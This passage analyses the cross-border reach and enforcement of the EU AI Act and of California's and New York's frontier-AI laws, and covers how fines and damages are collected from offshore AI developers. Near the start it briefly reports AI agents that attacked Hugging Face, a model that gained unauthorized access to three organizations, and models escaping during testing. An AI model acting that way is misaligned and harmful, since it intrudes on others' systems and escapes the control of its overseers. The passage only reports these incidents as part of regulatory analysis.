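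The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. It did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said it had not asked every provider because it was already in close contact with some (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). She later said the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

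In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October it emerged that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One case concerns the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the other concerns an Anthropic model that gained unauthorized access to three organizations.

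The main legal doubt about applying the EU's AI Act to OpenAI and Anthropic is whether it covers models still being tested, not whether it covers American companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies when a model escapes during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Constantin reported that lawyers think this exemption means the Act doesn't cover testing.

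The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model, including versions it makes after release. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks lasts for that model's whole life. The Commission could therefore argue that the duty covered the escaped agents if they came from the same training run as a model already on sale in Europe, but the companies would have the better argument if the agents came from a new run.

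The public can't yet tell which is true, because the Commission declined to say which model versions are available in the EU, according to Cornelißen. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) noted that the AI Office had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but the guidelines contain no significant explanation, which adds to the doubt.

Staffing is another limit. The evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. The Commission has proposed draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year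 fining clock*). That would make it harder to escape a fine by stalling, but it wouldn't help officials find a dangerous model before its release.

### Models that never leave the company

Under the guidelines, a developer that uses a model only internally still places it on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. This would cover an unreleased model that screens European job applicants, but probably not one that helps engineers design its successor, although the latter could be far more dangerous.

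*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites Pistillo's finding that the AI Act applies, with only narrow exceptions, to AI systems used inside a company. That would help with the job applicants, but not necessarily with the engineers, because the duties to test for catastrophic risks belong to providers of models. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how the rules on internal use would operate in practice.

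California's and New York's laws deal with this better because their duties begin with training, even if the developer never sells the model. A large developer must normally send the state a summary of internal risks every three months. Its framework must also cover the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The laws therefore cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models, and no one has to show that those models are on the market.

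### How far New York's and California's laws reach

New York's RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. One team of engineers in Manhattan could be enough to show that a company developed a model partly in New York. The word "operating" may cover more cases. If a New Yorker downloads Subsidiary's weights and runs them at home, the model is operating in New York even though Subsidiary has done nothing there. The Act does not limit the word to operation by the developer, though Subsidiary would argue that it must be read that way.

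California's SB 53 has no territorial limit, so Morrison Foerster concludes that it may apply outside the state. Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply elsewhere. Both can be right, because the presumption only requires a judge to determine where the regulated conduct took place.

In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), employees who lived in other states sought overtime under California's Unfair Competition Law for work they had done outside California, noting that Oracle had decided from California not to pay it. The state's Supreme Court rejected the claim because the decision itself was not unlawful and the unlawful failure to pay happened elsewhere.

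Under SB 53, the unlawful act might be failing to publish a framework or to report an incident. Subsidiary would argue that any failure to publish happened offshore, where it is based. The attorney general would reply that the incident report was due at a state office in California. The state would have a much easier case if Parent's engineers had run the training from California, because the activity that made Subsidiary a frontier developer would then have taken place there.

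The US Constitution limits both states. It gives Congress power over trade between states and with foreign countries, and courts have inferred that states may not interfere too heavily with that trade. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although farmers raised nearly all of those pigs in other states. The Court rejected the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how people do business elsewhere.

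A state can therefore be fairly confident that it may set conditions on models sold to its residents. Its legal position is weaker if it regulates a developer with no connection to the state. In *Ross*, the Court said that the Illinois takeover law it struck down in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) had regulated parties with no connection to Illinois. New York's express limit should protect most of the RAISE Act, but a developer would have a serious constitutional argument if its only link to New York were that a stranger there had downloaded its model. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on the ground that they regulate trade between states.

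### Do strict rules drive developers away?

In August 2024 OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it covered any developer doing business in California, so moving headquarters would not avoid it. His reply is convincing when a duty depends on sales, because a developer can escape the duty only by giving up its customers in the state. It is less convincing for SB 53, which has no sales test, so a developer that moved its engineers and training out of California would have a stronger argument that the law doesn't apply.

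Companies keep products out of the EU, usually for months rather than permanently. Google left the EU out when it launched its Bard chatbot in 2023, but made it available there that July. Meta's social network Threads reached the EU in December 2023, five months after it opened elsewhere. In 2024 Apple withheld its Apple Intelligence features from the EU, blaming the bloc's competition rules for large platforms, and brought them to European iPhones in April 2025. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was then under negotiation. Within days he said it had no plans to leave.

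Most of these delays concerned privacy or competition law, so they are only indirect evidence about safety rules. The companies involved were also rich and had many European customers. Smaller suppliers may behave differently, because a lawyer's fee can exceed what a small app earns in Europe. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that the EU's privacy law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and cut the arrival of new ones by half.

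Whether a developer complies with a market's rules or leaves probably depends on how its earnings there compare with the cost of complying. If Parent sold access to the model and made $100 million a year from it in the EU, it would be foolish to give that up to avoid $20 million of testing. But if Subsidiary gives the weights away, the group may lose almost nothing by excluding Europe, and it saves the $20 million if no other market requires the testing. A large market's rules therefore have the least influence on developers that publish their weights.

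When a market's pull on developers is strong, its laws can also protect people elsewhere. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the *Brussels effect*. Companies often follow EU rules everywhere because making two versions of a product costs more. Safety testing is well suited to this, since testing a model before selling it in Germany also benefits its users in California. Filters on the images a chatbot will generate are easier to apply country by country, as xAI did with Grok.

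Keeping an untested AI model out of Europe also protects Europeans less than keeping out most unsafe products, such as cars, because criminals elsewhere can still use the model against European companies.

### The invented release, with and without the EU

Suppose Subsidiary publishes the weights in 2027, after the RAISE Act takes effect. The table compares a worldwide release with one whose license and download page exclude the EU.

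| Law | EU included | EU excluded |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Subsidiary is the provider and must test the model, reduce its risks, appoint a representative and report serious incidents | Subsidiary has no duties if the exclusion holds, and a company that builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the provider |
| SB 53 | Applies if a court finds enough of the regulated conduct in California | The same |
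| RAISE Act | Applies if anyone developed, deployed or operated the model partly in New York | The same |

If the release includes the EU and the group skips the tests, Subsidiary has broken the AI Act before any accident happens. The Commission could order it to take the weights down and fine it up to a limit that depends on whose turnover counts. To prevent the release, the AI Office would have to act on the early notification while the model was still in training.

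If the release excludes the EU, the Commission may have no case, even after an attack that causes hundreds of millions of euros of damage in Europe. The AI Act's duties depend on where the model is supplied, not where it does harm. California and New York could still demand a framework and an incident report, but neither state requires a minimum level of testing. By leaving out Europe, the group would avoid the only one of the three laws that required the $20 million precaution.

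The AI Act doesn't compensate victims in either case. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, would help some of them if the model was released in the EU. They would have to prove that the model was defective, but not that anyone was careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can also claim against its importer or authorized representative, which might include the one appointed under the AI Act. But the directive covers individuals' injuries and damage to their private property and data, so businesses hit by a cyberattack couldn't claim under it.

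Competition law offers a way to cover harm in a market where the developer has not released its model. In *Intel v Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice confirmed that the EU can punish conduct abroad if it foreseeably has immediate and substantial effects in the EU. Lawmakers could write a similar test into an AI law, so that Subsidiary could not avoid responsibility for an attack on Europe by refusing to serve Europeans. However, a cartel usually knows which customers it is overcharging, while the developer of a model that anyone can download can foresee harm almost anywhere. Under such a test, every country could claim authority over every frontier developer, including those that had never done business there.

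## Collecting fines and judgments from a company abroad

A foreign company may not pay a regulator's fine. Officials then have to find and seize the company's assets, which they can normally do only inside their own country. Victims who win damages face the same problem, though courts abroad are more willing to help them than to help regulators.

### From decision to payment

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, explains how it collects unpaid fines in *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026). The company gets at least 28 days to pay. After that, Ofcom can ask a British court to confirm the debt and then obtain orders that let bailiffs seize and sell the company's British assets. If the company has none, Ofcom must look for assets and people in other countries, and needs a foreign court to recognize the British judgment. Ofcom adds that some online services have deliberately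 made this harder by incorporating in places whose company registers contain little information.

Appeals can delay payment for years even when a company has plenty of local assets. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court has to confirm each Irish fine before the company owes it. Google, Meta and TikTok all have large businesses in Ireland, so they will probably pay if they lose. In Britain, Reddit must pay a £14.47 million privacy fine in full after dropping its appeal, according to Wraight's *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn* (2026).

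Ofcom has a harder time collecting fines from small foreign websites. In October 2026 its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told members of parliament that companies had paid only two of its eleven fines under the Online Safety Act, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Four sites had blocked British visitors, and three were operating as before.

These figures understate how often foreign companies obey Ofcom, because it fines only those that have already failed to comply. Rep. Warren Davidson's office (2026) said Ofcom had sent 197 demands for information to businesses with US addresses, and that almost all of the businesses complied. Davidson wants to stop such demands, so he has no reason to exaggerate Ofcom's success.

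### When a court has power over a foreign company

Victims who sue for damages need a court with personal jurisdiction over the defendant. American courts can hear any claim against a company if they are in the state where it is incorporated or has its main office. Owning a subsidiary in another state rarely gives that state's courts the same power. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), Argentine residents sued the German carmaker Daimler in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped the military dictatorship kidnap and kill workers. They argued that the court had jurisdiction because Daimler's American subsidiary did business in California. The Supreme Court held that Daimler was not "at home" in California even if that business counted as its own.

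In any other state, a court can hear the claim only if the company deliberately dealt with the state and the claim arises from or relates to those dealings. An injury there is not enough. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), a police officer at an airport in Georgia seized about $97,000 from two gamblers, who then sued him in Nevada, where they had a home. The Supreme Court held that Nevada's courts had no power over the officer because he had done nothing there.

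In the invented group, Subsidiary would rely on *Walden* because it posted the weights for the whole world and dealt with nobody in California. Its victims would have a stronger argument if they focused on the training. If Parent's engineers trained the model in California on Subsidiary's behalf, then Subsidiary did the risky work there, and the lawsuit is about that work.

Some countries claim much wider powers. French law lets a French citizen sue a foreign company in France even if the dispute has no other connection to the country.

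If Subsidiary ignored a Californian lawsuit, it would probably lose by default. Its money is offshore, so the victims would have to ask a court there to enforce the judgment. Courts that follow English law, as many offshore courts do, generally enforce a foreign judgment only if the defendant was present in the foreign country when the case began or accepted the foreign court's authority. The asbestos victims in *Adams v Cape* failed because the English court decided that Cape itself had never been present in the United States, although its subsidiaries had. Subsidiary might therefore be safer ignoring the lawsuit than defending itself, since arguing the merits would count as accepting the Californian court's authority.

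### Why foreign fines are harder to collect than damages

Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "[t]he Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," and courts still generally follow this rule. Punishment is an exercise of state power, and judges who collected foreign fines would be using their own country's power to enforce policies it might reject. Deciding which foreign fines deserved enforcement would also involve judges in diplomacy.

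Courts therefore have to decide whether a debt is a punishment. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), a creditor tried to collect in Maryland on a New York judgment against a company director. New York made officers personally liable for their company's debts if they signed a false statement about its finances. The US Supreme Court held that this liability was not a penalty, because the money went to an injured creditor and not to the state. The creditor also took the judgment to Ontario, and the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, agreed.

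Most American states, including California, have a uniform law that requires their courts to enforce many foreign awards of money but excludes fines and other penalties. If a European court ordered Parent to compensate victims, the victims could usually collect in California, as long as the trial was fair and the court had proper jurisdiction. The European Commission couldn't use the same law to collect a fine.

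Under the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, member countries agree to enforce one another's civil judgments. It covers Britain, the EU except Denmark, and a few other countries. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it. The convention excludes taxes and administrative matters, and claims about defamation, privacy, intellectual property and some breaches of competition law. A court may refuse to enforce punitive damages.

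The law firm Katten suggests that Ofcom could use the convention to collect a fine abroad once an English court has turned the fine into a debt. That is doubtful, because the debt still comes from an administrative penalty.

The convention would also do little for the victims of an AI model that a company released from abroad. A judgment about an accident normally qualifies only if it concerns death, physical injury or damage to tangible property, and the act that caused the harm took place in the court's country. Subsidiary released its model from elsewhere, and a cyberattack mostly damages data and business. Countries may still enforce such judgments under their own laws, but the victims would then have to rely on the rules on presence and consent.

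### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs of faces from websites and sells a facial recognition service to police and intelligence agencies. Five European regulators have fined it for breaking privacy law.

| Regulator | Fine | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2022 | £7.5 million | Clearview appealed, and the case continues |
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
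| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid, and officials failed to deliver the decision |
| France, 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid, and the regulator added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | Unpaid, and the regulator began looking at the company's managers |

The EU fines total €95.7 million. Clearview has no establishment in the EU and has not paid them, according to the privacy group noyb (reported by Foo and Marchandon, October 2025). After the French fine, Clearview's chief executive argued that EU privacy law did not apply to the company because it had no offices or customers in France (Fortune, 2024). Clearview has also never appointed the EU representative that privacy law requires, which makes it harder for regulators to deliver documents to the company (Vlačihová, *60 miliard tváří*).

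In Britain the parties are still arguing about whether the law applies. A tribunal threw out the £7.5 million fine in 2023 because Clearview served only foreign police and government agencies. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, and two months later let Clearview take the case to the Court of Appeal, according to the British privacy regulator, the ICO (2025). In October 2026 Clearview was arguing that its technology does not monitor people's behavior and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If the order could do that, it threatens Clearview much more than the fine does, though Britain would have trouble enforcing either in New York.

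European officials and campaigners have turned their attention to Clearview's managers. The chair of the Dutch regulator, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could fine them personally. According to PPC Land, the regulator considers directors liable if they know about violations and could stop them but choose not to. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors, because managers can go to prison for some privacy violations under Austrian law. A criminal case would also let prosecutors use EU-wide procedures, which would make it risky for Clearview's executives to visit Europe.

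Americans who sued Clearview at home didn't need a foreign court's help, and they got further. In March 2025 a federal judge in Illinois approved a settlement that gave them a 23 percent stake in the company because it could not afford a large cash payment. The stake was then worth about $52 million.

### 4chan's lawsuit against Ofcom

The American message board 4chan has refused to cooperate with Ofcom. In October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, with daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom added £520,000, mostly because 4chan had no effective age checks to keep children away from pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) also lists further penalties totalling £800 a day, which could run until June 1. In total, 4chan could owe up to about £594,000.

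4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, asking the court to declare, in effect, that the Online Safety Act was unenforceable against them (Covington (2025)). Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case in September 2026. Foreign governments and their agencies are generally immune from lawsuits in the United States, with an exception for commercial activity, and he held that Ofcom had acted as a regulator, not a business. He wrote that the forums wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

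Contreras did not decide whether the fines violate the constitutional right to free speech, but he noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate it, and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. These remarks are not binding, but they fit the older rule against collecting foreign fines. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), Preston Byrne, a lawyer for 4chan, treats them as a victory. He also quotes Dawes accepting that Ofcom may have to give up on recovering the money if foreign courts get in the way.

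A 2010 law, the SPEECH Act, stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American free-speech standards. Two bills in Congress would extend this ban to foreign "censorship" laws.

- **The GRANITE Act** would bar enforcement of foreign fines and orders under such laws, remove the foreign government's immunity and let Americans ask a court to declare the order unenforceable. They could not win damages, according to R Street's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans*.
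- **The HOMEFRONT Act**, which Davidson introduced in September, would also bar extradition and official cooperation with foreign investigations, and let Americans sue the foreign regulator.

Like the pending AI bills, both will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them. Wyoming's House passed a similar bill after lawmakers weakened it to respect federal immunity law (Tech Policy Press). The weakened bill would not have changed 4chan's case against Ofcom.

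Foreign regulators already have little hope of collecting fines through American courts, so the federal bills would mainly make it riskier for them to try and harder for them to investigate. An AI developer might also try to use such a law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that computer source code is protected expression. A developer could argue the same about publishing weights, though the argument is weaker because weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read. A developer could more easily object to publishing a safety framework, since the GRANITE Act would cover some compulsory disclosures.

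### Chevron's Canadian subsidiary

Private claimants with a valid judgment can still fail to collect if the debtor's local assets belong to another company in the group. In 2001, Chevron bought Texaco, an oil company that had worked in the Ecuadorian Amazon for almost three decades. Residents sued in Ecuador over pollution in the region, and in 2011 a court there ruled against Chevron. After appeals, the judgment stood at $9.5 billion. Chevron had almost no assets in Ecuador, so in 2012 the residents tried to collect in Ontario from Chevron and its subsidiary Chevron Canada.

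The residents trying to collect their judgment against Chevron in Canada won on jurisdiction. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada held that a court asked to enforce a foreign judgment does not need a connection to the dispute. But in 2018 the Ontario Court of Appeal refused to let them take Chevron Canada's assets. Chevron Canada did not owe the debt, and Chevron owned it only indirectly, through several other companies. The residents had not shown the kind of abuse that justifies piercing the corporate veil. Canada's Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal in 2019.

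An American judge found in 2014 that the residents' lawyers won the Ecuadorian judgment through fraud, including bribery. The Canadian decision did not depend on that finding, and would have protected Chevron Canada against a judgment won honestly too. One of the three appeal judges left open whether a creditor with a valid judgment might deserve an exception.

### Brazil's seizure of Starlink's money

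Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court treated X and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, as one corporate group when collecting X's fines. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office during a dispute over orders to block accounts. Moraes suspended X throughout Brazil after it failed to appoint a new local representative, and he froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts. In September he had 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) transferred to the government to pay X's fines, including about 11 million reais from Starlink.

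Moraes reasoned that Musk ran both X and Starlink, so they formed a single economic group in practice and each could be made to pay the other's fines. Starlink objected that it had no part in the dispute and had received no hearing. X and Starlink's parent, SpaceX, were separate companies with different shareholders, so investors who had never owned any of X paid part of its fines. Critics could also cite Brazil's Civil Code, under which, since 2019, belonging to the same economic group does not by itself justify disregarding a company's separate legal status. Moraes's defenders could answer that X had deliberately left nobody in Brazil to receive his orders.

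X appointed a representative, paid its remaining fines and returned to Brazil in October. The suspension probably influenced X more than the seizure did, since X was losing about 20 million users in one of its largest markets, and $3.3 million was trivial for Musk's companies. SpaceX now owns X, so the complaint about different shareholders would be weaker today, but the objection based on the Civil Code would be as strong as before.

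### Blocking a service and pressing its suppliers

A regulator can act against local companies that a foreign service depends on. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a British court can order payment, advertising and search companies to stop serving a website. If that isn't enough, or probably won't be, the court can order internet providers to block access.

Companies may drop a customer without being ordered to. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after reports of child abuse videos on the site, and within days Pornhub removed millions of videos from unverified users.

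Blocking a website protects the public better than it collects fines. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the American provider of a suicide forum £950,000, and the provider did not pay. The forum then blocked most British visitors, and Ofcom's *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026) explains that this ended Ofcom's legal options for blocking the site. A court can order a block only while a service is breaking its safety duties, not because it owes a fine. A company can therefore leave the British market without paying. The forum's departure still helped, because far fewer people in Britain can now reach it.

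Regulators can contact a foreign company through its local representative, but they cannot necessarily collect money from that representative. In *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), the English High Court held that a representative appointed under European privacy law is not liable in place of the foreign company. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, expressly allows representatives to be held liable. The AI Act has no similar rule for the representatives of model developers.

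### Action against individuals

In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris. Telegram is based in Dubai, and French investigators said it had ignored their requests for information. Judges put Durov under formal investigation for complicity in crimes committed on the platform, set bail at €5 million and barred him from leaving France. Durov denied wrongdoing. A month later Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Judges later relaxed the travel restrictions, and lifted them in November 2025.

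French prosecutors are also investigating X. Police searched its Paris office in February 2026, and prosecutors summoned Musk and the former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. The inquiry began with X's algorithms and grew to include sexualized deepfakes made with Grok. Musk called it a political attack. Someone living in the United States can ignore such a summons, and countries seldom extradite people for conduct that is legal at home.

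Arresting local staff is quicker but less fair. In 2016 Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice president, because WhatsApp had not handed over messages for a drug investigation. Facebook owned WhatsApp, but Dzodan did not run it. Another judge released him the next day. Companies will stop hiring in a country that does this often, which leaves its regulators with even less leverage over them.

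Personal liability is a stronger threat to executives than a fine their company can pay. But it works only on people who live in or travel to the country enforcing the law, and only if that law makes their conduct a crime or lets regulators fine individuals. Ofcom could not bring a criminal case over the suicide forum because the offenses in the Online Safety Act did not cover what the forum did.

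### Collecting from Subsidiary

Subsidiary has $50 million offshore and no office in the EU. The table compares it with Parent.

| Debt | Collecting from Subsidiary | Collecting from Parent |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine under the AI Act | Almost impossible if it has no EU assets | Possible from its EU assets, if the decision names Parent |
| Californian or New York penalty | Almost impossible offshore | Easy, if Parent counts as a developer |
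| Damages from a Californian court | Possible if Subsidiary was present in California or accepted the court's authority | Easy, if Parent is liable |
| Damages from an EU court | Possible on the same test, applied to that country | Possible from its EU assets or in California, if Parent is liable |

The maximum fine of about $17 million on Subsidiary would therefore probably go unpaid. The Commission could order Subsidiary off the market, but Subsidiary has no revenue to lose. The Commission could more easily put pressure on a website that hosts the weights. Hugging Face, for example, has staff in Paris and would probably remove a file if the Commission ordered it to. People who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

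The victims' best chance of getting Subsidiary's $50 million may be to sue it where it is incorporated, because a court there clearly has jurisdiction and controls the money. They would need to move quickly, because Subsidiary could return its cash to Parent while a Californian case was under way. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that federal judges generally can't freeze a defendant's unrelated assets before judgment in an ordinary claim for damages. Some offshore courts can freeze money to support a foreign lawsuit, but usually only if they would enforce the eventual judgment.

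Action against individuals would also be difficult. Offshore companies often hire professional directors, who may never have seen the model, while the people who understood the risk work for Parent in California.

### Collecting from Parent

Parent has customers and assets in many countries, but it may hold them through subsidiaries. American technology companies often sell to Europeans through an Irish subsidiary, which signs the contracts and holds the bank account. If Parent did this, its creditors would face the same problem as the Ecuadorians in Canada. They could still go after Parent's shares in the Irish company if Parent held them directly, and those shares would be very valuable if the European business was.

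Parent would probably pay before anyone had to seize its assets. Suppose it earns $1 billion a year in the EU, and the Commission fines it $180 million, the maximum if Parent's turnover counts. That is about nine weeks of EU revenue. Refusing to pay would put the whole European business at risk, and Parent's executives would also want to pay so they could keep traveling there.

The victims have an even simpler route, because Parent's headquarters are in California. A court there has jurisdiction over Parent for any claim, and officials can seize its bank accounts without asking another country for help. Parent's main protection is the argument that Subsidiary alone owes the money, and the border matters because Subsidiary's $50 million is on the other side of it.
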